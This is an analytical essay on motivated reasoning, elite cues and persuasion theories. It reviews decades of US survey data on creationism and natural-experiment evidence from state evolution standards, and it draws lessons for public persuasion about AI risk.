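In motivated reasoning, a goal other than accuracy affects how someone judges evidence. The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied a form called identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion fits their group's views. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes this in Bayesian terms. The person sets the likelihood ratio according to how accepting the evidence would affect her standing with people who matter to her. Kahan considers this rational for the individual, because one citizen's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over an opinion her group rejects.

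Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people judge evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. In one experiment, he and his colleagues told some people about geoengineering, which might cool the planet without restricting business. Those with strong pro-market views then rated the evidence for global warming as stronger. Their earlier beliefs about the climate gave them no reason to do so, but accepting the evidence no longer threatened their commitment to free markets.

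Creationists have an obvious motive of this kind, because changing their minds would put their social ties at risk. If Kahan is right, arguments about AI should work reasonably well now and much less well once a party or church treats a position on AI as a test of loyalty. There may not be much time before that happens, since Kahan cites experiments on nanotechnology in which people divided along group lines as soon as they learned about the technology.

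The main objection is that differences in prior belief can produce the same data, and Kahan himself gives an example. Suppose everyone agrees that a study favours human-caused warming by 3 to 1. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60% confidence that humans are causing warming, so she now accepts the claim. Rita, a Republican, goes from 1% to 3% and still rejects it. Two other Republicans had already read the study, so their views don't change. A poll would show the parties moving further apart although nobody was biased. Similarly, a creationist could triple her odds that evolution is true and still give a pollster the same answer.

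*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, a theoretical paper by Little, shows that in a natural model of motivated belief, anyone whose beliefs are influenced by what they want to be true would reach the same beliefs, after any evidence, as some unmotivated Bayesian with different priors. Comparing how two parties react to the same message therefore cannot show whether motives affected their beliefs.

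In Kahan's best-known experiment, people interpreted a table of figures on gun control, and the most numerate were the most polarised. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five topics with a probability sample of 2,355 Americans. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and 8 points more likely after adjusting for prior beliefs. But numerate people did better whichever side the answer favoured. Some of the bias may come from the difficulty of the task. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, greatly reduced it by adding percentages to a similar table.

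Thinking harder doesn't seem to make people more partisan. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, had some participants judge arguments about global warming under a deadline while memorising a pattern of dots. Participants who were free to think judged the arguments more in line with their prior beliefs about the climate, but not more in line with their party. This is evidence against the idea that clever people mainly use their reasoning to defend their side. Motives may still matter, though. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a study of the 2016 presidential election, people gave more weight to news that pointed to the result they wanted, whether or not they had expected that result.

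The test of motivated reasoning most useful to campaigners may be one that varies the order of information. A motive can distort only what a person learns after acquiring it, so order should matter if people are reasoning from a motive, but not if they are Bayesian. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, told people which party's politicians backed a ballot proposition, either before or after giving them reasons for or against it. The order made no difference. They then assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against if they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely if they learned it beforehand. People who campaign about AI, on either side, may therefore be more prone to motivated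 reasoning than the public they hope to persuade.

Motivated reasoning might also produce a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Coppock thinks Kahan's theory predicts frequent backfire, but none of the experiments in Coppock's book found any. In the discussion with Coppock's other critics, Little disagreed about the prediction, arguing that motives would more often weaken a message's effect than reverse it. If so, the rarity of backfire is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Kahan's theory, but not against the theory itself.

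### Receiving, accepting and sampling

In the model John Zaller presents in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), people who follow politics more closely receive more political messages. People accept a message unless they can see that it conflicts with their existing commitments, and those who follow politics closely are better at seeing such conflicts. They answer survey questions using whichever accepted ideas come to mind first.

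More attentive people receive more of the other side's messages but accept a smaller share of what they receive. Suppose very attentive people receive 90% of the messages and accept 10% of those. Moderately attentive people receive half and accept half, and inattentive people receive 10% and accept 90%. The moderately attentive would accept 25% of all the messages, compared with 9% for each of the other groups, so a one-sided campaign would change their views most.

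Zaller's model also explains non-attitudes differently. A person who gives inconsistent answers about AI may have several real but conflicting thoughts about it, such as memories of a useful chatbot and a frightening film, and a question's wording can bring one of them to mind.

People often recognise a conflict through an elite cue, which is a signal from a trusted leader, party or institution about what to think. Attentive people of all parties should move towards the shared position when leaders agree, and attentive partisans should divide along with their leaders when they don't. Consistent with this, *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that when party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to differ more from each other than less educated ones do.

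Cues and information can have different effects. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran ten experiments on masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 85,191 responses. In October 2020, telling people that Donald Trump endorsed a vaccine made strong Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing, and average willingness fell by 9 points. In 2022, information about boosters raised willingness by more than 8 points, with similar effects across parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a nonpolitical figure, also raised willingness in 2020, by 5.5 points, without dividing the parties. These figures measure stated intentions, and they are not strictly comparable across years because later experiments covered only people who had not yet had the relevant dose.

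Cues also affect opinion on new technologies. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, people's support for solar geoengineering was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale when they heard about it from a member of their own party rather than the other one. Little and Nunnari found that an endorsement from a voter's own party had more than twice the effect of a favourable reason. Following such a cue can be rational if the voter has found her party's judgement reliable.

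The important cues on creationism came from pastors and religious broadcasters. Zaller's model implies that opinion on AI will depend heavily on whether political leaders take opposite sides. An excellent argument could persuade supporters of both parties this year, but one party's supporters could reject it next year because a president attacked it.

### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain why the quality of an argument sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, which is called the central route. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise, which is called the peripheral route.

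In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students arguments for requiring them to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments increased support for it and weak ones reduced it. Students who would not be affected were influenced more by whether the proposal came from a national education commission or a high-school class.

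Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed by the central route, through careful thought about an argument, last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more. This is discouraging for campaigners who hope to warn the public about AI, because people who rank the issue low may not think carefully about it. A famous scientist's name may win agreement from someone who isn't paying attention, but that agreement may not last once they see an opposing advertisement. The theory also gives some support to campaigners who would open with jobs and children, which people already care about.

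Pupils studying evolution have a reason to pay attention, but exams reward them for knowing what the theory says, not for deciding whether it is true. Over a century of such lessons, many pupils may never have had occasion to weigh the case for evolution against their beliefs. The political scientist Jamie Druckman remarked in the critics' discussion that Coppock's book leaves differences in motivation and ability largely unexamined. The parallel movement Coppock reports may hold mainly among people whom a researcher has induced to read.

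### Intuition and vigilance

Paul Bloom and Deena Skolnick Weisberg argued in *Childhood Origins of Adult Resistance to Science* (2007) that some claims are hard to believe because they clash with how people naturally think. Young children readily explain nature by purpose, saying for instance that clouds are for raining, and a creator with intentions fits that habit better than natural selection does. Children also tend to assume that each kind of animal has a hidden, fixed nature (essentialism), which makes it seem impossible for one species to gradually become another.

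Bloom and Weisberg argue that resistance to science lasts into adulthood when people whom a child trusts defend the intuitive view. Many American pastors preach creation but not a flat Earth, which would explain why creationism persists while people accept that the Earth is round, even though it looks flat. Intuition alone cannot explain the difference, because both scientific views are counterintuitive.

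AI risk seems to fit some intuitions and conflict with others. People need no training to fear a stranger who is stronger and cleverer than they are. But Bloom and Weisberg also describe an early tendency to think of the mind as separate from the brain, and people who think this way may find it absurd that a machine could have aims. If so, campaigners would have trouble with that step of the argument, and a lesson on it might help more than another warning about extinction.

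Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most commentators suppose. They compare a claim with what they already know, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and wishes them well. Most mass persuasion, including most propaganda, fails because of this vigilance. It can also lead people to reject true claims when they have no good reason to trust the source.

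Mercier argues that strange beliefs spread because they have little effect on behaviour. In 2016, a rumour held that powerful people were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Many Americans said they believed it, but hardly any acted as though children were in danger there. One man turned up with a rifle, while some others just left the restaurant a bad review. Creationism similarly causes most believers no problems at work or at home, so they seldom have a practical reason to reconsider it.

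Belief in AI extinction may often be of this kind too. That would explain why voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely seldom made AI a priority, even if they weren't lying or answering at random. Mercier's account also implies that a campaign could raise the share of people who believe in the danger without changing how anyone votes.

### Where the predictions differ

Some of these theories can be true at the same time. A voter might weigh evidence like a Bayesian when the issue is an obscure tax, but protect her identity when it is abortion. Still, the theories make different predictions about whose beliefs will change, by how much and in which direction.

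| Account | Why creationism lasted | What to expect from arguments about AI | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating, with limits on how people read evidence | Believers distrusted scientists or had strong prior beliefs | Effects depend on trust in the speaker | People ignore new evidence from speakers they trust |
| Parallel persuasion | Small effects faded or met opposing messages | Similar small shifts in every group | The same information moves groups in opposite directions |
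| Identity-protective cognition | Accepting evolution threatened ties to the group | Good results until groups take sides, then poor ones | Group loyalty makes no difference once prior beliefs are equal |
| Zaller's model | Religious leaders kept sending the opposite message | Opinion follows leaders, and attentive partisans split first | Leaders divide but their attentive followers do not |
| Two routes | Pupils had little reason to weigh the evidence | Strong arguments work best on people who feel affected | Involved people find weak arguments as convincing as strong ones |
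| Intuitive obstacles | Evolution clashed with intuition, and trusted adults defended the intuitive view | Resistance centres on counterintuitive steps, such as machines having aims | People accept those steps as readily as the others |
| Mercier's account | The belief cost little, and believers did not trust its critics | More agreement, with little change in behaviour | New beliefs about AI reliably change votes |

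## Long-run surveys on evolution and religion

The theories above are all attempts to explain why creationism has lasted in the United States. It has become somewhat less common since about 2012, and estimates of the share of Americans who believe it range from a sixth to two-fifths, depending on the question asked.

The longest series is Gallup's, which starts in 1982 and so covers less than half of the century of science education cited in the pessimistic argument. Interviewers read out three statements in varying order and ask which comes closest to the person's own view. In one, humans developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life, and God guided the process. In another, they developed the same way, but God had no part in it. In the third, God created humans "pretty much in their present form" within about the last 10,000 years. The table gives some of the results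 from Gallup (2024).

| Year | God created humans in present form | Evolution guided by God | Evolution without God | Other or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 44% | 38% | 9% | 9% |
| 1993 | 47% | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| 1999 | 47% | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| 2006 | 46% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 2012 | 46% | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 2014 | 42% | 31% | 19% | 8% |
| 2019 | 40% | 33% | 22% | 5% |
| 2024 | 37% | 34% | 24% | 5% |

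For thirty years this trend supported the pessimists. Gallup's *In U.S., 46% Hold Creationist View of Human Origins* (2012) reported "virtually no sustained change" since 1982. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so averages are more reliable than single results, which rose from 40% in 2010 to 46% in 2012. Support for creationism averaged 45% in the nine polls from 1982 to 2008 and 38% in the three since 2017, a fall of about one-seventh.

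Belief in evolution without God rose much more, by 15 points between 1982 and 2024. Over the same period, creationism fell by seven points, God-guided evolution by four, and other answers by four. These net changes don't show that any creationist came to accept evolution. Some of the growth may have come from people who had always accepted evolution and stopped believing that God guided it.

### Miller's series

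Jon Miller of the University of Michigan and his colleagues compiled national surveys from 1985 to 2020 that asked people whether they agreed with a statement that doesn't mention God: "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." According to the University of Michigan's *Study: Evolution now accepted by majority of Americans* (2021), about as many people agreed as disagreed until around 2010. Agreement then rose from 40% to 54% in the decade to 2019. Among people who scored highest on a scale of religious fundamentalism, it rose from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019. The makeup of this group may have changed between those years, since people join and leave it. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that devout believers don't change their minds.

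Gallup recorded a much smaller change over roughly the same years. The share of people choosing either of its two evolution answers rose from 50% in 2008 to 55% in 2019. The difference may partly reflect how the surveys treated uncertainty. If about 40% of Miller's respondents agreed and about 40% disagreed, about a fifth were unsure, so acceptance could rise a good deal without many people abandoning creationism.

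Miller's team attributes the rise in acceptance mainly to education. The strongest predictors of acceptance were a college degree, college science courses and a good score on a test of scientific literacy, and almost twice as many Americans held a degree in 2018 as in 1988. Fundamentalism was the strongest predictor of rejection. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, reports that Miller and his colleagues had forecast in an earlier paper, covering 1985 to 2010, that acceptance would grow moderately as education spread and religion changed. Acceptance then grew, but that doesn't establish whether education or religious change was responsible.

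### What wording does

For years, Pew asked about evolution in two steps. Interviewers first asked whether humans had evolved or had existed in their present form since the beginning of time, then asked only those who chose evolution whether God had guided it. In spring 2018, Pew randomly assigned half of a sample to this format and gave the other half all three options at once. In the two-step version, 31% chose the "present form" answer, compared with 18% in the one-step version (Pew Research Center, 2019).

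Most of the difference came from white evangelicals and Black Protestants. Both groups were about twice as likely to accept human evolution when they could immediately attribute it to God, according to Christianity Today's *A Poll on Theistic Evolution*. In the one-step version, 58% of white evangelicals said humans evolved with God playing a role, and 38% said humans had always existed in their present form. Pew suggests that some religious people avoid the word "evolved" when it seems to put them on the secular side of a cultural divide. A 2006 experiment complicates this explanation. Pew asked half of a sample about their belief in God before asking about evolution, and the answers about evolution hardly changed. People seem to have wanted the answer itself to acknowledge God, even when they had just professed their faith.

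The wording of the options might explain the gap between Pew and Gallup. The one-step format cannot, because Gallup also offers guided evolution from the start and still finds about twice as many creationists. Gallup's creationist option says that God created humans within the last 10,000 years or so. Pew's says only that humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time, so it doesn't measure quite the same belief. Pew's middle option also includes evolution that God merely "allowed". Someone who mainly wants to affirm that God made us can therefore choose the creationist option in Gallup's question, but has to choose evolution in Pew's.

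Small changes in a survey can also create a false trend. The share of creationists in Pew's surveys dropped from 42% in 2006 to 31% in 2009. But Pew had shortened the question, removing an introduction that might have made evolution and creationism seem equally legitimate, and the 2009 survey was all about science, which may have attracted people who like the subject. Pew therefore did not treat the drop as a trend. In its four surveys from 2013 and 2014, the share stayed between 31% and 34%. *A longitudinal study of attitudes toward evolution among undergraduates* notes that the polling firm Harris put the share at 35% in 2013, about the same as in 2005.

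Pew used the one-step question again in its 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study of 36,908 adults. Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that 17% chose "present form", 47% chose evolution that God guided or allowed, and 33% chose evolution without God. The pessimistic argument usually relies on Gallup's figure, but about half of the people counted in that figure might accept human evolution if a pollster described it in terms that suited their faith. If so, they are a poor example of people whom evidence cannot persuade, although their answers would have changed because of the wording, not because of evidence.

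### Knowing a theory and accepting it

Kahan used two versions of Miller's statement in a survey of 2,000 Americans. He reports on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that 55% called the original statement true, and 81% did when it began with "According to the theory of evolution".

In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan breaks the answers down by religiosity and by score on a test of scientific reasoning. Among people with average scores, about 80% of the less religious called the original statement true, compared with about 30% of the more religious. The added words removed this gap. Many religious people therefore knew what the theory says about human ancestry but did not believe it. Religious people with higher scores were no more likely to accept it. Only about a quarter of those with exceptionally high scores called the original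 statement true.

Kahan concludes that the original statement measures religious identity and that polls of this kind provide no evidence about the quality of science teaching. If he is right, every pupil in a biology class could pass the exam without changing the poll figure, so the persistence of creationism would be weak evidence that teaching fails.

He overstates his case when he adds that belief in evolution has no correlation with understanding it, on the grounds that most people who accept the theory cannot explain natural selection either. A representative survey of 1,100 Americans, which tested knowledge of evolution in more detail, found that people who knew more were more likely to accept it, even after adjusting for religion and politics. The 81% figure shows only that people know one famous claim of the theory, not that they understand the evidence for it.

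Surveys about AI could likewise separate knowing an argument from accepting it. Someone may know that prominent researchers warn of extinction, and even be able to repeat their reasons, but still think they are wrong. A campaign that measured its success by how many people could state the argument would wrongly count that person as persuaded.

### Other countries

Miller and colleagues compared acceptance of evolution in 34 developed countries in 2005, and only Turkey, at 27%, ranked below the United States. More recently, Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) reported an online poll in which 39% of Americans were creationists, compared with 20% of Canadians. NCSE's *A new poll of Canadians and Americans on evolution and creationism* (2026) adds that 62% of Canadians thought humans had definitely or probably evolved.

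Americans differ less from people in some European countries than they appear to in Gallup's figures. *Reconciling evolution* reports that Pew found 29% of Greeks, 26% of Russians and 23% of Poles believed humans had existed in their present state since the beginning of time. These results are more fairly compared with the 31% to 34% of Americans who gave a similar answer to Pew's two-step question than with Gallup's 40%.

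Canada is evidence against the view that creationism lasted simply because people resist arguments for evolution, since Canadians presumably have much the same intuitions and reasoning ability as Americans. Bloom and Weisberg's account fits the comparison better, because it holds that creationism lasts only where trusted adults defend the intuitive view, and churches that do so are more common in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how schools are run, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of religion.

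### Three sources of change

The share of a country's people who hold a belief can change because individuals change their minds, because younger generations replace older ones, or because people leave the groups that teach the belief. Only the first is persuasion in the ordinary sense, and repeated surveys of different people cannot distinguish it from the other two.

Miller's team tracked changes in individuals' attitudes by following about 5,000 Americans, born between 1971 and 1974, for 33 years, starting in middle school. The University of Michigan's *The evolving attitudes of Gen X toward evolution* (2024) reports that while at school, a third of them had no attitude toward evolution and 44% would say only that it was probably true or probably false. In the 15 years after high school, 28% decided that it was definitely true and 27% that it was definitely false. By 2020, when they were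 in their late forties, 30% considered it definitely true and 23% definitely false.

Most of these people made up their minds after their school biology lessons, and they split almost evenly. The totals changed only a little after that, though some people may have switched in opposite directions and offset each other. The study suggests that opinion is easiest to change before it settles. If many adults today are as undecided about transformative AI as those pupils were about evolution, we can infer little about them from how firmly fifty-year-old creationists hold their views.

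Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. In Pew's 2014 telephone survey, 72% of adults under 30 accepted evolution, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. People who came of age in the past ten years make up about a sixth of American adults. If they replaced people from the oldest group and nobody changed their mind, acceptance would rise by a sixth of that 20-point gap, or about three points a decade. That would explain more than half of Gallup's five-point rise between 2008 and 2019, but less than a quarter of the 14-point rise in Miller's series.

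Generational replacement may reduce creationism even less from now on. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 35% of adults under 35 were creationists, close to the 38% of those aged 55 and over. The main difference was that younger adults were more likely to believe that God had no part in evolution (31% against 20%). However, Gallup interviewed only 175 people under 35, so the true age gap in creationism could be much wider.

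The third source is falling religious affiliation. Christians made up 78% of American adults in 2007 and 71% in 2014, according to The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds*, and 62% in the 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study. In 2017, Gallup found that 9% of people with no religion were creationists, compared with 37% of Catholics and 50% of Protestants and other Christians.

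If the 16% of adults by which the Christian share shrank had been as creationist as Christians in general (about 46%), and then became as creationist as people with no religion (37 points lower), national creationism would fall by roughly six points. That equals the whole decline in Gallup's series between 2007 and 2024. But people who drift away from a church were probably never its most fervent members. If they resembled Americans who seldom attend services, of whom 21% were creationists, the fall would be only about two points.

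Religious decline has slowed or stopped. Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) found that the Christian share of U.S. adults had been fairly stable since 2019, and that 29% of adults had no religious affiliation. Pew's *Religious affiliation* put the unaffiliated share at 28% in the first half of 2026. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI, 2026) also found 28%, based on 40,000 interviews in 2025.

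The pause may not last, since only 56% of people aged 18 to 24 identified with a religion in the 2023–24 study, compared with 74% of that age group in 2007. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* attributes the earlier decline largely to generational replacement, although every generation also became less religious as it aged. If affiliation stays level for long, its decline will no longer be reducing belief in creationism, and later Gallup polls should give a clearer idea of how strong the other causes are.

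The three sources overlap. A woman who leaves her parents' church at twenty and comes to accept evolution counts as an individual who changed her mind, a member of a less religious generation and part of Christianity's decline. Polls also cannot establish which change came first. She may have accepted evolution because she had left the church, or left the church because a biology course made her doubt what it taught.

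The change also differed by party. Between Gallup's 2012 and 2024 polls, belief in creationism fell from 41% to 24% among Democrats but only from 58% to 55% among Republicans. Some of this difference is probably sorting, with religious conservatives leaving the Democratic Party and secular people joining it. The difference would also fit Zaller's model if Democrats were hearing more from leaders who treat acceptance of science as part of what their party stands for.

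### Education and polarisation

In Gallup's 2024 poll, 26% of college graduates were creationists, compared with 49% of people with no more than a high-school education. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed answers from about 2,000 people in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. They found that the gap in acceptance of evolution between more and less fundamentalist people was wider at higher levels of education.

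Suppose that, among people without much science education, each step up the scale of fundamentalism halves the odds of accepting evolution. By their estimate, the same step among people with more science education would multiply the odds by a further 0.55, leaving about 28% of the original odds. Political differences also widened with education. The political gap clearly widened as scores on a test of scientific literacy rose, but the evidence that the religious gap did too was too weak to rule out chance.

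One possible explanation is that educated people are better at defending what their group believes. Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest that education may simply make people more confident, so they take firmer positions regardless of what they know. The pattern could arise even if college persuades people to accept evolution. For example, 100 fundamentalists might start college, 20 of whom accept evolution. By graduation 40 accept it, and 30 of those have stopped being fundamentalists. A survey would then find 70 fundamentalist graduates, only 10 of whom (14%) accept evolution. College would seem to have made fundamentalists less likely to accept evolution, even though acceptance doubled in the original group.

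The researchers found polarisation by education on stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and, along political lines, climate change, but not on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. People argued about those last two without making them part of the wider conflict between left and right or between religious and secular Americans. This is evidence against Kahan's suggestion that groups divide over a new technology as soon as they learn about it. Party differences on AI are still small, so AI currently looks more like genetically modified food than like evolution, but a technical subject can become partisan, as climate change did.

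Miller attributes the rise in acceptance to education, a causal claim that needs more than a correlation to support it. Acceptance in Miller's series rose by 14 points in about ten years. The share of American adults with a college degree went from roughly 20% to 35% between 1988 and 2018. In Pew's 2014 survey, 73% of graduates accepted evolution, compared with 53% of people with no more than high school. Even if college caused that entire 20-point difference, the increase in graduates would have raised national acceptance by only three points over those thirty years, unless graduates also influenced the people around them.

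College probably didn't cause the entire difference. Children of secular, well-off parents are more likely both to go to college and to accept evolution, and they might have accepted it without going. Teenagers who already find evolution convincing are more likely to choose science courses, while those from strict religious families may avoid them or pick a college that teaches creation. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income or church attendance at the time of the survey, but seldom for what a person believed at fifteen. Adjusting for current religion can also mislead if education changed it, as in the example of the 100 students.

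Gallup's *In U.S., 42% Believe Creationist View of Human Origins*, from 2014, reports that 64% of people who said they were very familiar with evolution accepted it, compared with 28% of those who said they were not too or not at all familiar with it. But Gallup called it "an open question" whether creationists would change their minds if they learned more. To answer that question, researchers need a natural experiment, such as a change in what a state required schools to teach.

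## School reforms as natural experiments

American schools taught little or no evolution for much of the century in which creationism is said to have withstood science education. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) reports that only a quarter of biology textbooks from 1900 to 1919 covered evolution. In the 1920s, at least 20 states considered banning the teaching of evolution. Tennessee convicted the teacher John Scopes under its ban in 1925 and did not repeal the law until 1967. The Supreme Court ruled against such bans in 1968 and, in 1987, against laws requiring equal time for creationism.

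Even in this century, many pupils heard little about evolution. In 2007, the political scientists Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer surveyed a nationally representative sample of biology teachers in public high schools. They reported in *Science* in 2011 that 28% of teachers consistently taught evolution as the National Research Council recommended, 13% openly promoted creationism or intelligent design (the idea that an intelligent being designed living things), and the other 60% or so mostly avoided taking a side. In the part of this survey that Arold analysed, a third of teachers spent fewer than five class hours a year on evolutionary processes, and 71% stressed that parts of the theory might turn out to be wrong.

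Plutzer, Glenn Branch and Ann Reid repeated the survey in 2019 and reported in 2020 that the average time spent on human evolution had risen from 4.1 to 7.7 class hours. The share of teachers who presented evolution as established science and gave creationism no credence rose from 51% to 67%. Creationism therefore survived alongside a few hours of often hesitant teaching about evolution. To find out whether it resists teaching, researchers need to compare pupils who were taught more evolution with similar pupils who were taught less.

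### Comparing pupils before and after a reform

State science standards set out what pupils in public schools should learn, and textbooks and exams tend to follow them. Reviewers scored each state's coverage of evolution in 2000 and 2009 on a scale from 0 (no coverage or creationist coverage) to 1 (very comprehensive coverage). Between those years, 22 states expanded their coverage (counting the District of Columbia as a state) and 15 reduced it. Kansas went from 0 to 0.96, while Connecticut fell from 1.00 to 0.59. Most changes were smaller, and the average was 0.36 for expansions and 0.13 for cuts.

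A simple comparison of states would be misleading, because states where more people accept evolution may also write better standards. Arold instead compared cohorts, meaning pupils who started high school in the same year, within each state. Suppose 50% of the last cohort before a reform come to believe in evolution, and 60% of the first cohort after it. If belief rises from 55% to 59% over the same years in a state without a reform, the estimated effect is 10 minus 4, or 6 points. His statistical model makes many such comparisons at once:

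belief = β × score + state effect + cohort effect + survey-year effect + personal characteristics + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the cohort effect removes national trends. The number of interest, β, is the effect of moving from a score of 0 to 1.

The comparison is fair only if nothing else changed belief among the same cohorts at the same time. Arold accepts that reforms reflect politics, but argues that their exact year is close to accidental because it depends on when governors face election and education board members' terms expire. Florida's board voted four to three to adopt evolution in 2008, after a last-minute change of wording to "the scientific theory of evolution". In Texas, the board narrowly rejected two proposals to weaken coverage of evolution before passing a subtler one in 2009.

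These disputes continue. Florida's draft science standards of autumn 2026 played down evolution, Blad (2026) reported in *Florida's 'Anti-Ideology' Science Standards Downplay Evolution, Climate Change*. After criticism, officials restored detailed instruction on evolution to the draft, according to ArcaMax's *After criticism, Florida adds evolution back into science lessons*.

### What the reforms changed

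Arold measured knowledge with a national science test for 17- and 18-year-olds, adult belief with the General Social Survey, and occupation with a very large census survey. The belief question, asked between 2006 and 2016, was whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. The table gives the estimated effects of moving from a score of 0 to 1, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors in the 2022 working paper.

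| Outcome | People | Average | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly at the end of high school | 15,520 | 32% | +5.8 points | +2 to +10 |
| Belief in evolution as an adult | 1,801 | 58% | +33.3 points | +12 to +54 |
| Average of 13 measures of religiosity | 1,801 | 50% | −2.9 points | −16 to +10 |
| Average of 17 conservative political attitudes | 1,801 | 43% | −0.2 points | −11 to +10 |
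| Working in life sciences | 6,460,650 | 0.15% | +0.035 points | +0.01 to +0.06 |

The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Arold (2024), reports the same main results. Fuller coverage of evolution increased students' knowledge of it, their belief in it as adults and their chance of a career in life sciences, without reducing religiosity or changing political attitudes. The career effect is small, at about 35 extra people per 100,000 (23% of the average), but choosing an occupation takes more commitment than answering a survey.

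Several placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, support a causal reading. Fuller coverage of evolution did not improve pupils' answers on other scientific topics. When Arold randomly reshuffled the reform years among the reforming states 1,000 times, the actual estimate for belief was larger than at least 95% of the reshuffled estimates. The standards do not bind private schools, and he found almost no effect on knowledge there (0.3 points). But with only 3,160 private-school pupils, that estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus 12 points, so it cannot rule out an effect as large as the one in public schools.

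Another of these tests is harder to interpret because the scores also measure coverage of the history of the Earth and the universe. One might therefore expect fuller standards to raise acceptance of the Big Bang and continental drift, but acceptance fell by an estimated 19 and 18 points, with margins of error of about 20. Arold counts both questions as placebos, but the results could equally mean that samples this small produce large swings by chance.

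The findings are evidence against Kahan's view that the survey question on evolution measures religious identity and so provides no information about teaching. If the reforms changed people's answers without making them less religious, the answers must partly reflect what schools taught.

It is less clear whether the lessons changed the minds of the most committed. The estimated effect was large among people raised as mainline Protestants and smaller among those raised as evangelicals or without religion. People raised without religion mostly accept evolution anyway, so there were fewer of them to persuade. Identity-protective cognition would predict a smaller effect among evangelicals, but the sample included only 171 of them, too few to show that they really responded less.

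### The persuasion rate of 79%

In the 2022 working paper, the rise of 33.3 percentage points is 57% of the average level of belief in evolution, which was 58%. Arold divided the same rise by the 42% of the sample who did not believe in evolution to get a persuasion rate of 79%. He notes that this exceeds most estimates for the media, such as the 3% to 8% for Fox News.

However, the 42% is the wrong denominator for pupils who learned nothing about evolution, because people in the sample had studied under standards with an average score of 0.63. The model implies that belief would be about 37% at a score of 0 (58 − 0.63 × 33.3), which would leave 63% to convince and give a persuasion rate of 33.3/63, or 53%. Arold considered calculating a rate from people who studied before the reforms, but rejected this because they differed from later pupils in other ways.

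*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes this "forward" rate from a "backward" rate, the share of believers who hold their belief because of the message. About 70% of people taught under the fullest standards (a score of 1) would believe in evolution. The backward rate would then be 33.3/70, so 47% of those believers would hold their belief because of the standards.

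All of these rates are very uncertain. Arold's method would give a persuasion rate of 29% if the true effect were at the low end of its range, 12 points, and an impossible 129% if it were at the high end. The sample has only about two people for each combination of state and cohort, so an estimate has to reach about 21 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 10 points, a study of this size could detect it only when chance made the estimate at least twice that large, so the published figure may well be too high.

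The estimate also changes with the method. It is 26 points if the sample starts with pupils who entered high school in 1995, and 63 points if the model includes a separate trend for each state. Without adjusting for the personal characteristics, it is 20.5 points and no longer statistically significant. If exposure were close to random, this adjustment should make little difference on average, though it can in a small sample.

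The expansions matter most to anyone hoping to persuade people by teaching them more, but the evidence for their effect is weaker. When Arold analysed them separately, belief rose by 20 points, with a range from −5 to +45. It rose by 43 points when he left out people whose standards scored in the top or bottom fifth. The cuts reduced belief by a statistically significant 27 points, but the method he used here normally counts every reform equally, whatever its size. If it did so here, 27 points would be far too large a drop. The cuts averaged 0.13, and the main estimate implies a drop of about 4 points for a cut of that size and 14 for the largest cut, in Connecticut.

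The effect on belief is also surprisingly large given how little pupils' knowledge improved. The test questions were hard, so a pupil could have accepted evolution without being able to answer them. Standards may also have changed belief by means other than explaining evolution, for instance by removing disclaimers that made it sound doubtful. In the 2007 teacher survey, teachers in states with a score of 1 were 33 percentage points more likely than similar teachers in states with a score of 0 to spend at least five hours on evolution, but they were not clearly more likely to stress the scientific consensus. Because this comparison is between states, other differences between them may explain the result.

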